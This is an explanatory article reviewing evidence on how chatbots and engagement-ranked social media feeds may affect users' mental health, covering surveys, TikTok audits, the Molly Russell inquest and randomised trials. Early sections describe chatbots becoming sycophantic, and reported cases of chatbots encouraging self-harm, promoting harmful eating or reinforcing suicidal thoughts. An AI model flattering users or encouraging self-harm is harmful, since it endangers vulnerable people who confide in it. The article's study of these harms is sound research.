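# Harms of chatbots and recommendation algorithms to users' mental health

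## Which systems and which harms are in question?

Recommender systems and chatbots are two kinds of artificial intelligence that billions of people use. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts or videos a user sees on services such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. A chatbot is a program that converses in text or voice, and the best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Researchers, clinicians and bereaved families have linked both to mental health harms, from low mood and loneliness to delusions and suicide. Many users report that chatbots help them. How much of the harm the software causes, and in whom, is still disputed, and the answer differs from one harm to another.

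### What the systems do and who uses them

A recommender system selects from far more material than anyone could look through. It predicts how each user will react to each candidate post, such as whether they will press "like" or watch a video to the end, and ranks the posts largely by those predictions. Because developers train it on records of what users did before, it learns to predict engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. It takes a user's mood into account only if the company finds some way to measure it.

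*Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp together averaged 3.64 billion daily users between July and September 2026. Two of those apps mainly carry private messages, so the number of people who scroll Meta's feeds is lower. Across all platforms, the marketing agency We Are Social counted 5.79 billion social media "user identities" in April 2026, though some people have more than one. The count in October 2015 was just under 2.27 billion, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026*. The typical adult internet user spends 18 hours and 36 minutes a week on social media and online video, or more than two and a half hours a day, according to Marcomm News' *Digital 2026*.

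Modern chatbots run on a large language model, a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then adjust the model so that people like its replies. Because people tend to like agreement, this step can make the model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with, flatter or validate users whether or not they are right. A chatbot writes new text in reply to an individual user, whereas a recommendation feed selects from what other people have made.

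GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US Congress's audit office, distinguishes general-purpose chatbots, which can discuss almost anything, from purpose-built ones, which are designed for a task such as teaching breathing exercises. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised neither kind for mental health care. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI play a friend, partner or fictional character. But a chatbot's category is a poor guide to how people use it. Wei (2025) told a US House committee that many people use general-purpose chatbots for therapy, companionship and romance.

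OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users, up 200 million in two months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). We Are Social estimated that generative AI tools had 2.42 billion users in total. About half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026).

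### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

The best figures for young people come from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). Its November 2025 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, which corresponds to about 8.2 million people. This matches the "nearly one-fifth" that GAO gives for the same ages and year. An earlier survey, described in Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025), put the share at about one in eight.

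Of those who had sought advice, 42.8% did so at least monthly, 91.7% called it somewhat or very helpful, and nearly two-thirds had told nobody. McBain and colleagues also found that the odds of asking a chatbot were 1.89 times as high among young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health. Some users therefore already have care, and users are more likely than non-users to have been in some difficulty already, which complicates almost every later comparison between the two groups.

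Other surveys give much higher numbers, mostly because their questions are broader. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found that nearly two-thirds of the 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 it surveyed used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). A pupil who asks ChatGPT whether one bad chemistry test will ruin their grades counts towards that figure, but might not call the exchange mental health advice. Some surveys also calculate their percentages from chatbot users alone.

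### The harms, from mild to severe

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of the harms attributed to chatbots. A scoping review maps what researchers have written on a subject without pooling their results into one estimate. The team searched five databases, found 3,137 articles and kept 119. The review did not cover recommendation feeds. Critics have attributed most of the same harms to feeds, but delusions are chiefly a worry about chatbots.

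Low mood is the mildest harm. A person feels sadder, more anxious or less satisfied than before but still gets on with life. Loneliness is the distress of having less closeness than one wants, and it can be both a reason for using a chatbot and a result of using one. Among Danish high-school students in the review, those who used chatbots for social support were lonelier than the others, and loneliness was one of their reasons for starting a conversation. Forum posts about teenagers' heavy use of Character.AI mention lost sleep and falling school performance. Poor sleep raises the risk of several serious illnesses, including psychosis.

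Emotional dependence is a felt need for the chatbot, with distress when it is unavailable. When the companion service Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Estimates of how common dependence is depend heavily on the questionnaire. One study put 76% of 1,000 users at light to moderate dependence. Diel and colleagues note that such scales often take their questions from research on smartphone or internet addiction, that some mix emotional need with practical reliance, and that nobody has yet checked them against clinical assessments. The study therefore does not show that three-quarters of users are unwell, and a bond with a chatbot can be harmless or welcome.

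Disordered eating ranges from harsh dieting and bingeing to anorexia and bulimia, which can be fatal. The review includes a case in which a chatbot promoted harmful eating behaviour among teenagers. Self-harm means deliberately injuring oneself, with or without a wish to die. Some Replika users have written on forums that the chatbot encouraged self-harm.

Delusions are false beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. They are one sign of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disordered thought. Mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy, with little sleep and poor judgement, and it can include delusions. Journalists have called such episodes in chatbot users "AI psychosis". "AI-associated psychosis" is a safer name, since doctors do not recognise these episodes as a separate diagnosis and the term can be used without knowing whether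 the chatbot caused the illness, worsened it or merely featured in it.

Suicide is the gravest outcome. Several families have sued chatbot companies over a relative's death, alleging that the chatbot reinforced the person's suicidal thoughts. Diel and colleagues see these lawsuits as a reason for research, but they caution that allegations untested in court don't show how common such deaths are or what caused them.

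The review itself arranges harms differently, sorting 22 types from 32 papers of theory and commentary into five groups: psychiatric and psychological harm, harm to behaviour and relationships, harm to thinking and learning, failures in what the chatbot writes, and problems of privacy and governance. The last two groups are conditions that might lead to harm rather than psychological harms themselves, yet they drew the most attention. Thirteen papers raised data privacy and twelve raised false information, while nine raised emotional dependence and nine raised the danger to people in severe or suicidal states. These counts measure only how often papers raised a concern. Diel and colleagues call this conceptual work speculative because nobody knows how often most of the 22 occur or how they affect users.

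They also divided all 119 papers by subject, and the kinds of work behind each subject are very uneven.

| Subject | Papers | Most common kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms in general | 32 | Theory and commentary (all 32) |
| Chatbots as mental health support | 29 | Tests of replies to invented prompts (18) |
| Overreliance in thinking and study | 15 | Correlational studies (5) |
| Emotional and social dependence | 36 | Correlational studies at one point in time (19) |
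| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Theory and commentary (6) |

The strongest evidence in the review is on overreliance. In experiments, people who handed a mental task to a chatbot did worse on later tasks. This harm is quite different from depression or suicide. For psychosis, the most severe condition on the list, the team found no study that measured an effect on patients. The review deliberately excludes benefits, includes papers that had not passed peer review, and does not grade the quality of any paper, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

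### A fall in well-being and a disorder

Most large studies of feeds and chatbots use well-being measures, in which people rate their own mood, loneliness or satisfaction with life. A disorder, by contrast, is a clinical diagnosis. For major depression, a clinician looks for several symptoms that occur together, last at least two weeks and cause real distress or trouble in daily life. Most people whose well-being scores fall by a few points are not ill, but a small decline can be enough for someone who was already close to meeting the criteria for a disorder to meet them.

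### What each kind of study can show

A case report describes one patient, or a handful, in detail. It can establish that something happened and suggest how, and it is often the earliest warning of a rare harm. Because it has no comparison group, it cannot show how often the harm happens or whether it would have happened anyway.

Much chatbot research tests the software without involving users. In a vignette study, researchers write messages that a distressed person might send and score the replies. This can reveal dangerous answers before anyone receives them. But researchers usually start a new conversation for these tests, while real users have long chat histories that can change what the chatbot writes. Users may also ignore bad advice.

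A one-time survey can show how common a behaviour is and what is associated with it. The JED Foundation's survey found that pupils who turned to AI in emotional distress reported poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that the data could not show whether AI use contributed to the distress or distressed pupils were more likely to turn to AI.

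Cohort studies follow the same people over time, so they can show which of two problems came first. One study in the review surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression at the start predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This is evidence against the idea that dependence on chatbots causes anxiety or depression, at least for those teenagers over that interval. Something else, such as trouble at home, could still cause both.

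A randomised trial deals with hidden causes by assigning people to conditions by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike, so researchers can attribute later differences to the condition. This applies only to comparisons between the assigned groups. Diel and colleagues describe a trial with 981 participants in which the assigned condition made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Heavier use may have hurt them, or people who were struggling may have used it more, and randomisation cannot show which. Trials are also usually short, and researchers cannot ethically assign anyone to something they expect to cause serious harm.

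When a trial is impossible, researchers can sometimes use a natural experiment. They look for an event that exposed some people to a technology but not others, for reasons unrelated to their mental health, such as a platform's launch in some places before others. This method can cover whole populations over several years. Researchers must assume that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which they can make plausible but cannot prove. The evidence on companion chatbots is still too limited for much research of this kind. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst who advises the US Congress, wrote that much of what is known comes from short-term studies or company disclosures.

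### Small average effects and rare severe ones

To compare studies that use different questionnaires, researchers express the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, and call the result the effect size. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from the average. Suppose a questionnaire scores low mood from 0 to 100, and people who stay off an app average 40 with a standard deviation of 10. If the app's users average 41, the effect size is 1 divided by 10, or 0.1, which is small. If they average 45, it is 0.5. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Even at 0.5, the groups overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen user would have a worse score than a randomly chosen non-user 64% of the time, compared with 53% for an effect of 0.1 and 50% for no effect.

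The same scale applies to benefits. *The Unproven Cure* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a pooled analysis of randomised trials in which chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.31 standard deviations, about three points on the imaginary questionnaire.

A small average effect can still matter when the population is huge. If non-users' symptom scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and clinicians worry about anyone above 50, then about 15.9% of non-users are in that group. Raising everyone's score by one point would increase the share to about 18.4%. Among a billion users, that increase would be about 25 million people.

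A small average effect can also hide severe harm to a few users. Suppose the app leaves 9,990 of every 10,000 users unchanged but raises the symptom scores of the other ten by 30 points, making them severely ill. The average rises by 0.03 points, an effect size of 0.003. A trial would need roughly 1.7 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this effect, yet among a billion users the app would have made a million people seriously ill. A trial that finds no average effect therefore provides little evidence about harms as rare as psychosis or suicide.

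The number of distressed users does not show how many a chatbot has harmed. According to Diel and colleagues, OpenAI used its own automated classifiers in 2025 to estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, showed signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. Many people in a group as large as ChatGPT's user base would be suicidal or deluded even if ChatGPT did not exist. Without knowing this base rate, we cannot tell how many of the million the chatbot harmed, how many it helped and how many it did not affect.

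## How could a recommendation algorithm make someone's mental health worse?

A recommendation algorithm could harm users by choosing posts that hold their attention, whether or not those posts are good for them. It may show more distressing videos to someone who lingers over them, or keep someone watching when they should be asleep. Researchers know much more about what these algorithms recommend than about how the recommendations affect users.

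### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens an app, the software first gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the person follows, and posts from strangers that resemble what the person has watched before. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a Chinese short-video platform where this step cuts billions of videos to several million. A model then predicts how this particular user would react to each candidate. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, which the company chooses, and adds up the results. A simple version is:

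score = w1 × P(click) + w2 × P(comment) + w3 × expected watch time

P(click) and P(comment) are the predicted probabilities that the user will click or comment. The software sorts the candidates by score and sends the top ones to the user's phone, 10 to 20 at a time on the Chinese platform.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms for *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They describe the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a weighted sum of engagement predictions, to which platforms often add hundreds of other terms, including some that push down clickbait or spam. X also describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements in the notes it published with its code in 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about that code, a predicted like has a weight of 0.5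 and each predicted second of viewing has a weight of 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds of viewing add as much to the score as a like that is certain to happen.

Suppose a teenager has just fallen out with her friends, and the software is comparing two videos for her. One shows a dog learning to swim, and the other lists signs that your friends secretly dislike you. This example uses invented weights of 1 for a click, 10 for a comment and 0.05 for each second of watching.

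| Video | P(click) | P(comment) | Expected watch time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog learns to swim | 0.30 | 0.01 | 12 seconds | 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 1.00 |
| Signs your friends dislike you | 0.20 | 0.04 | 30 seconds | 0.20 + 0.40 + 1.50 = 2.10 |

The upsetting video ranks much higher, although she is less likely to click on it. The algorithm counts thirty seconds of viewing the same whether she feels dread or delight.

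A company can add a term for displeasure to the formula. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a large negative weight to the predicted chance that a user would press something like "not interested", according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Suppose that chance is 0.01 for the dog video and 0.04 for the upsetting one. With a weight of −20, the scores become 0.80 and 1.30, and the upsetting video still ranks higher. With a weight of −40, they become 0.60 and 0.50, and the dog video ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on the weight the company picks, and on users pressing the button often enough for the model to predict when they will.

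The user's reaction then becomes training data. If the teenager watches the upsetting video for 50 seconds, the model may raise its estimate of how long she will watch similar videos from 30 seconds to 34, which adds 0.20 to the score of each. The next batch contains more of them, she watches some, and the estimate may rise again, creating a feedback loop. The software collects no reactions to videos it never serves, so a wrong prediction that she dislikes dogs could last for a long time.

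Ranking of this kind keeps people on the apps longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that gave some users a mostly chronological feed. Over three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

### Repeated exposure to self-harm and thinness

The most serious worry is that the feedback loop will reinforce a user's distress. Someone in a low mood lingers on a sad video, the feed shows more like it, and watching many of them deepens the mood or makes self-harm or extreme dieting seem normal.

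Researchers audit a recommendation algorithm by opening new accounts, operating them by a fixed rule and recording what the platform recommends. In 2023, Amnesty International did this on TikTok with accounts posing as 13-year-olds. Within 20 minutes of an account showing an interest in mental health, more than half of the videos TikTok recommended to it were about mental health struggles. Several videos recommended in a single hour romanticised, normalised or encouraged suicide.

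Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) repeated the exercise in France with three accounts. A researcher watched posts about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. Within 15 to 20 minutes, the feeds were almost entirely videos about mental health, up to half of them sad or depressive. Two of the accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and the third did in under three hours.

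The team then had automated accounts replay parts of one account's viewing history, and the effect was weaker. When 4.9% of the videos watched were sad, almost 13% of the next recommendations were sad, and when 7.6% were sad, 16% were. Viewing history had less effect on recommendations of self-harm videos. Amnesty International suggests the effect was weaker because some of the original videos had disappeared and because a real phone may send TikTok more information. Part of the difference may also come from the method. The automated accounts stopped reacting to videos while they collected recommendations, so they measured only one round of feedback between viewing and recommendations, whereas the researcher's accounts continued that feedback for hours.

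Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) varied the accounts' behaviour more systematically in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*. In January 2026 they ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week and collected 8,727 recommended videos. Half the accounts began by searching for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half for phrases such as "depression help". Some then watched mental health videos for 25 extra seconds, some skipped them, and some watched every video for the same few seconds. Mental health videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them (18 of the 40 videos each account viewed per day), 11–13% for accounts that skipped them, and about 16–20% for accounts that treated all videos alike.

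The opening search made little difference to the quantity of these videos, but it did affect the mix. Accounts that had searched for help and then lingered got more supportive than harmful videos, while those that had expressed distress got more harmful than supportive ones. Every group received some potentially harmful videos. Most of these promoted relentless positivity or self-diagnosis, but some concerned suicide or self-harm. Jamie and colleagues conclude that one search has a lasting effect on a feed. However, every account in the study made a search, so the study can't show how much of the remaining 11–20% a new user would have seen anyway. Amnesty International's three accounts received sad videos in their first five minutes, before they had shown any preference.

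Recommendations of weight-loss content may follow a similar pattern. *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* (Solheim and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier field experiment in which platforms suggested more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity, a movement that encourages people to accept their bodies. A model that predicts engagement can link two subjects with opposite messages simply because they attract the same viewers.

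The most alarming percentages come from accounts that researchers had already steered towards harmful content. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025) used accounts posing as a 15-year-old girl who had previously engaged with posts about suicide, self-harm and depression. It judged 96% of the videos that TikTok then recommended, and 97% of Instagram's, likely to be harmful. Its definition of harmful included themes of intense hopelessness that might do harm only when seen in large amounts. The foundation does not claim that its results represent a typical child with these interests, but they show what a feed can come to recommend after a user engages with such posts.

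### What test accounts cannot show about real users

A test account follows a fixed rule, but a real teenager who watches a sad video may next watch football, message someone or put the phone down. Amnesty International acknowledges that rewatching every sad post may not represent real behaviour. Even so, a feed may narrow quickly. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran bots programmed to favour gaming or food videos, and later papers cite the study as showing that a feed can narrow within about 200 videos. The median TikTok user watches around 90 a day, according to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025), so 200 is a little over two days of viewing.

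Audit findings also go out of date quickly because platforms keep changing their software. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier findings reproduce poorly and stay valid only briefly. Audits disagree about whether age affects what users are shown. In one, accounts with a stated age of 13 were shown harmful content sooner than older accounts were, but Jamie and colleagues cite another that found almost no difference between young people's and adults' accounts. Audits can also misclassify videos. When a person checked 100 of the labels assigned by Jamie and colleagues' software, the software scored about 65 out of 100 for detecting potentially harmful videos, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

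The main limitation of test accounts is that they have no mental health to measure. Researchers can use them to establish that a platform will serve certain material to a user who behaves in a certain way, but not how many users behave that way, whether those users went looking for the material, or how viewing it affected them.

There is less evidence for that last link. The Molly Rose Foundation cites a study in which a third of participants reported carrying out the same or similar self-harm after seeing it on Instagram. It also cites a systematic review that found both harmful and protective effects, but mostly harmful ones. The foundation acknowledges that more research is needed on the strength of any causal link. People who already harm themselves are more likely to seek out such posts, so self-harm that follows seeing a post was not necessarily caused by it. *AutoLike* (2025) describes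 a survey of 78 TikTok users who were already patients at an Italian eating disorder centre for young people. Of these, 43% said the app had shown them content they hadn't asked for that promoted eating disorders as a way of life.

### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017. The 2022 inquest had a detailed record of what a real user saw, which the audits lack. In her last six months, Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, and 2,100 of them (about 13%) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide (Malay Mail, 2023). *UK Coroner orders major online platform to provide to his court their proposals* (Wilkins, 2022) summarises the inquest's finding that algorithms supplied more of the same kind of material and that she viewed it in binges.

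The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that some posts romanticised self-harm, while others discouraged Molly Russell from talking to people who might have helped. He concluded that the material had probably worsened her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way", according to The Independent. Meta, which owns Instagram, had argued at the inquest that the content was "nuanced and complicated" and that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves online. In October 2022, Walker sent a report on preventing future deaths to Meta, Pinterest, Snap, Twitter and the British government, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Molly Russell* (2022).

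A coroner's finding about one death is stronger evidence than a family's allegation because the coroner has heard testimony and seen disclosed records. But "more than minimal" is a low threshold. Molly was already depressed, and the finding does not establish that she would have lived without the posts.

### Social comparison, displaced time and habit

People judge their looks and lives partly by comparing themselves with others. A feed could make that comparison harsher by picking, from millions of posts, those that get the most attention, such as ones showing striking bodies or enviable holidays. The evidence for this is mostly self-reported. In a poll of 1,000 young people in France for Amnesty International, more than half said they often saw disturbing content, including idealised bodies and posts promoting eating disorders. Some 58% said such content affected them, for example by making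 them sad or lowering their self-esteem, as did 75% of women aged 16 to 21. These answers show that the experience is common, but not whether the respondents would have felt better about themselves without the feed.

A recommendation algorithm could also worsen someone's mental health by taking up their time. The typical adult internet user spends two and a half hours or more each day on social media and online video, which must replace some other activity. People could become lonelier if it replaces time with friends, but perhaps little changes if it replaces television, and some people use the same apps to arrange to meet. The experiment with chronological feeds shows that ranking affects how long people stay, but it does not show what they would otherwise have done.

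A habit forms when someone repeats an act in the same setting until the setting alone prompts it. Endless scrolling encourages this repetition because the feed has no last page where a person might stop. On the platform that Luo and colleagues describe, a video starts as soon as the app opens, and one swipe brings the next. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for five seconds or more. Users can't predict when a good video will appear, and unpredictable rewards are especially effective at keeping a behaviour going. More than eight in ten of the young people in the French poll said they spent too much time on social media. This suggests that many would like to use it less, but it doesn't show that they are addicted.

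### The sleep reminder that increased late-night use

Lost sleep is a more direct route to illness, and a large randomised experiment shows that a feed can affect late-night use. A Chinese platform with more than 400 million daily users recruited 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers it was late and time for bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a small bonus to the reminder videos' scores for those users, which made a reminder more likely to appear in their feeds. The bonus stopped once a user had received one. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others.

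Use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the treatment group, and total use was 2.18% higher, which is a little over two minutes a day for someone who spends the typical 1.8 hours on the platform. These effects are very small, at about 0.06 and 0.02 standard deviations. But they are averages over the whole treatment group, and only 18.5% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other users. For people who saw a reminder because of the experiment, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% and total use by 13.5%. The increase outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

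Luo and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop. Before the campaign, the software had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have enjoyed them, so it had little data to correct its low estimate of their interest. The bonus pushed one such video, intended to get people to go to bed, into the feed. People watched, and their reactions became training data. When the platform updated its model, the feed moved towards what they seemed to like.

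Several results fit this account. After the bonus ended, treated users were still recommended a larger share of games, anime and sport videos than other users were, and a smaller share of videos on books and current affairs. The categories that gained most tended to be those already recommended to fans of celebrity content. The reminder did not affect live streams through the ranking of short videos, and viewing of live streams did not change.

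Because users were randomly assigned, it is clear that the campaign raised use, but the explanation for the increase is an inference from viewing logs. The feed changed only slightly, with games rising from about 3.9% to 4.1% of recommendations, and celebrity entertainment gained proportionally less than games. Luo and colleagues also expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are consistent with this, but the differences between groups are too small to distinguish from chance. Treated users became more likely to watch what they received in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations matched their interests better or that they felt more warmly towards the app. The study measured time on the app and did not measure sleep or mood.

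### What people click and what they say they want

People sometimes engage with posts they say they don't like. Economists call the wants they infer from behaviour revealed preferences, and the wants people express when asked stated preferences. A feed that ranks by engagement treats revealed preferences as what people really want, and a company might defend this by saying that people watch what they like. But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

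Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 they collected the top ten tweets from the ranked feeds of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated the tweets in mixed order. Compared with the newest tweets, the ranked ones left users angrier by 0.27 standard deviations, more anxious by 0.12 and sadder by 0.09, but also happier by 0.12. Users wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18.

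At least on Twitter, then, the gap between what the engagement algorithm showed users and what they said they wanted was mostly in political content. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by what users said they wanted, anger, sadness and anxiety fell and happiness rose. Users rated their reactions to one tweet at a time, so the study can't show whether a month of such tweets changes anyone's mood. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a wider gap among young adults choosing news. The feeds they put together differed from the engagement feed more than a random ordering did.

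Solheim and Wang designed an experiment that bears more directly on mental health. They planned to ask at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26 what they would pay to avoid weight-loss videos, then see whether those who wanted to avoid the videos managed to skip them in a simulated feed. On a real app, it seems hard to avoid unwanted content. In the French poll, 69% had tried to avoid toxic content, but only one in five young people said they had succeeded. TikTok users also complain that pressing "Not Interested" does not stop similar videos, according to *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026).

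Stated preferences don't measure health either. A depressed person may sincerely ask for more posts about despair because the posts feel true or make them feel less alone. When the Molly Rose Foundation's researchers gave positive feedback on videos about hopelessness and suicidal thoughts, the apps promised more such videos for 30 days. Asking users what they want could therefore correct some errors of ranking by engagement and still serve an ill user badly. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking can alter how often users encounter problems such as harassment, but seldom change well-being enough for a typical platform experiment to detect. Trials designed to measure well-being are therefore important.

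## What do experiments show about feeds and mental health?

In randomised trials, people who left Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks felt slightly better on average. These trials can't show whether the ranking algorithm was the reason, because people who leave also stop hearing from friends there and seeing their posts. To test the algorithm, researchers have to change the ranking while people keep using the same platform. Only a few experiments have done this, and most were designed to study politics.

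### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

In a deactivation study, researchers pay some users to leave a platform temporarily and compare them with users who stay. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) describe the best-known early example, run before the 2018 US midterm elections, in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. They recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much money each would want for giving up Facebook for four weeks. The 61% who named less than $102 entered the trial. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them $102 to deactivate their accounts, and confirmed by checking their profile pages that more than 90% stayed away.

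Leaving Facebook freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People spent more time watching television alone and with friends and family, and they also used other social media less. Their score on an index of well-being, which covered happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, improved by 0.09 standard deviations. That is 25–40% of the typical benefit of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy. Their replies to brief daily text messages about how they felt also improved, but too little to distinguish from chance. About 80% said leaving had been good for them, yet even after four weeks away they wanted a fairly large payment to stay away longer.

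*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the next large trial, which was about 20 times the size and took place before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers ran it in partnership with Meta, which had no power to block the results. They recruited 19,857 adult Facebook users and 15,585 adult Instagram users in the United States, and paid 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks. The others received $25 to stay away for only the first week. Both groups were therefore paid to leave, and the trial measured the effect of five extra weeks away. After the election, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

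People who left Facebook scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the comparison group, and people who left Instagram scored 0.041 better. Both effects are very small, and the evidence for the Instagram effect is weaker. The researchers had planned to examine 61 outcomes, most of them political, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, the Instagram effect missed the threshold they had set in advance.

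The trial also gives a clue about why people felt better. Phone records showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The benefit of leaving Instagram, at least, can't have come from extra time offline. Using Instagram must have been slightly worse for people than using the apps that replaced it, which could be partly because of the ranking, the photographs or the people posting them.

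Leaving Facebook mainly benefited people over 35, while leaving Instagram mainly benefited women under 25. The second pattern fits the common worry about young women and social comparison. But the researchers had not planned these comparisons, and a new trial would need to confirm the results. Participants also knew whether they had left the platform, which may have affected their answers.

In a 2025 meta-analysis in *Scientific Reports*, Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten smaller studies of people taking a break from social media, with about 4,700 participants in total. They found no significant effect on positive mood, negative mood or life satisfaction. Trials this small could easily miss an effect of 0.06, so the result doesn't contradict the 2020 trial, but it is evidence against a large average benefit from a short break.

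### Facebook's spread across American colleges

Facebook opened to students at Harvard in 2004 and reached other American colleges in stages. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this as a natural experiment in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). They tracked students' answers to a national health survey and compared colleges that already had Facebook with colleges that did not yet have it. Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. The researchers mainly attribute this to students comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers.

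The study covers an early version of Facebook. Allcott and colleagues point out that the site had no news feed during the college roll-out. Students looked up one another's profile pages, and no algorithm chose posts for them. The study therefore can't be evidence that ranking algorithms cause harm, but if its estimate is right, a social network can harm its users' mental health without one.

### Changing the ranking while people stay

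The broadest test of ranking ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer and had them install a browser extension. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the person saw them. A control group kept the platform's own ranking. Everyone else received one of five alternatives for the rest of the study:

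- Two algorithms moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and careful reasoning. One of these also moved down insults, threats and outrage.
- One replaced political posts with posts likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes about the two parties.
- One added news from reliable outlets.

The experiment measured mental health with the World Health Organization's five-question well-being index, which asks how often people have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The average change across the five algorithms was −0.003 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, and none of the five had a detectable effect by itself.

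People's experience of the platforms became slightly worse. The researchers asked whether participants had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they thought was bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* offers two guesses about the cause. The team had not tested the algorithms on users first, and reading more about political opponents may be depressing.

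The null result on well-being is less informative than the size of the study suggests. Participants averaged only eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, compared with the hour a day that people saved by leaving Facebook in 2018. The extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones, where most social media use happens. The researchers designed the algorithms to reduce political hostility or improve knowledge of the news, not to help people who were depressed.

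Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested a simpler change, switching users between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could estimate the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

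Switching on the feed algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved some political opinions to the right. The survey also asked about life satisfaction, but not about symptoms of depression or anxiety. Switching the algorithm on or off did not detectably change well-being.

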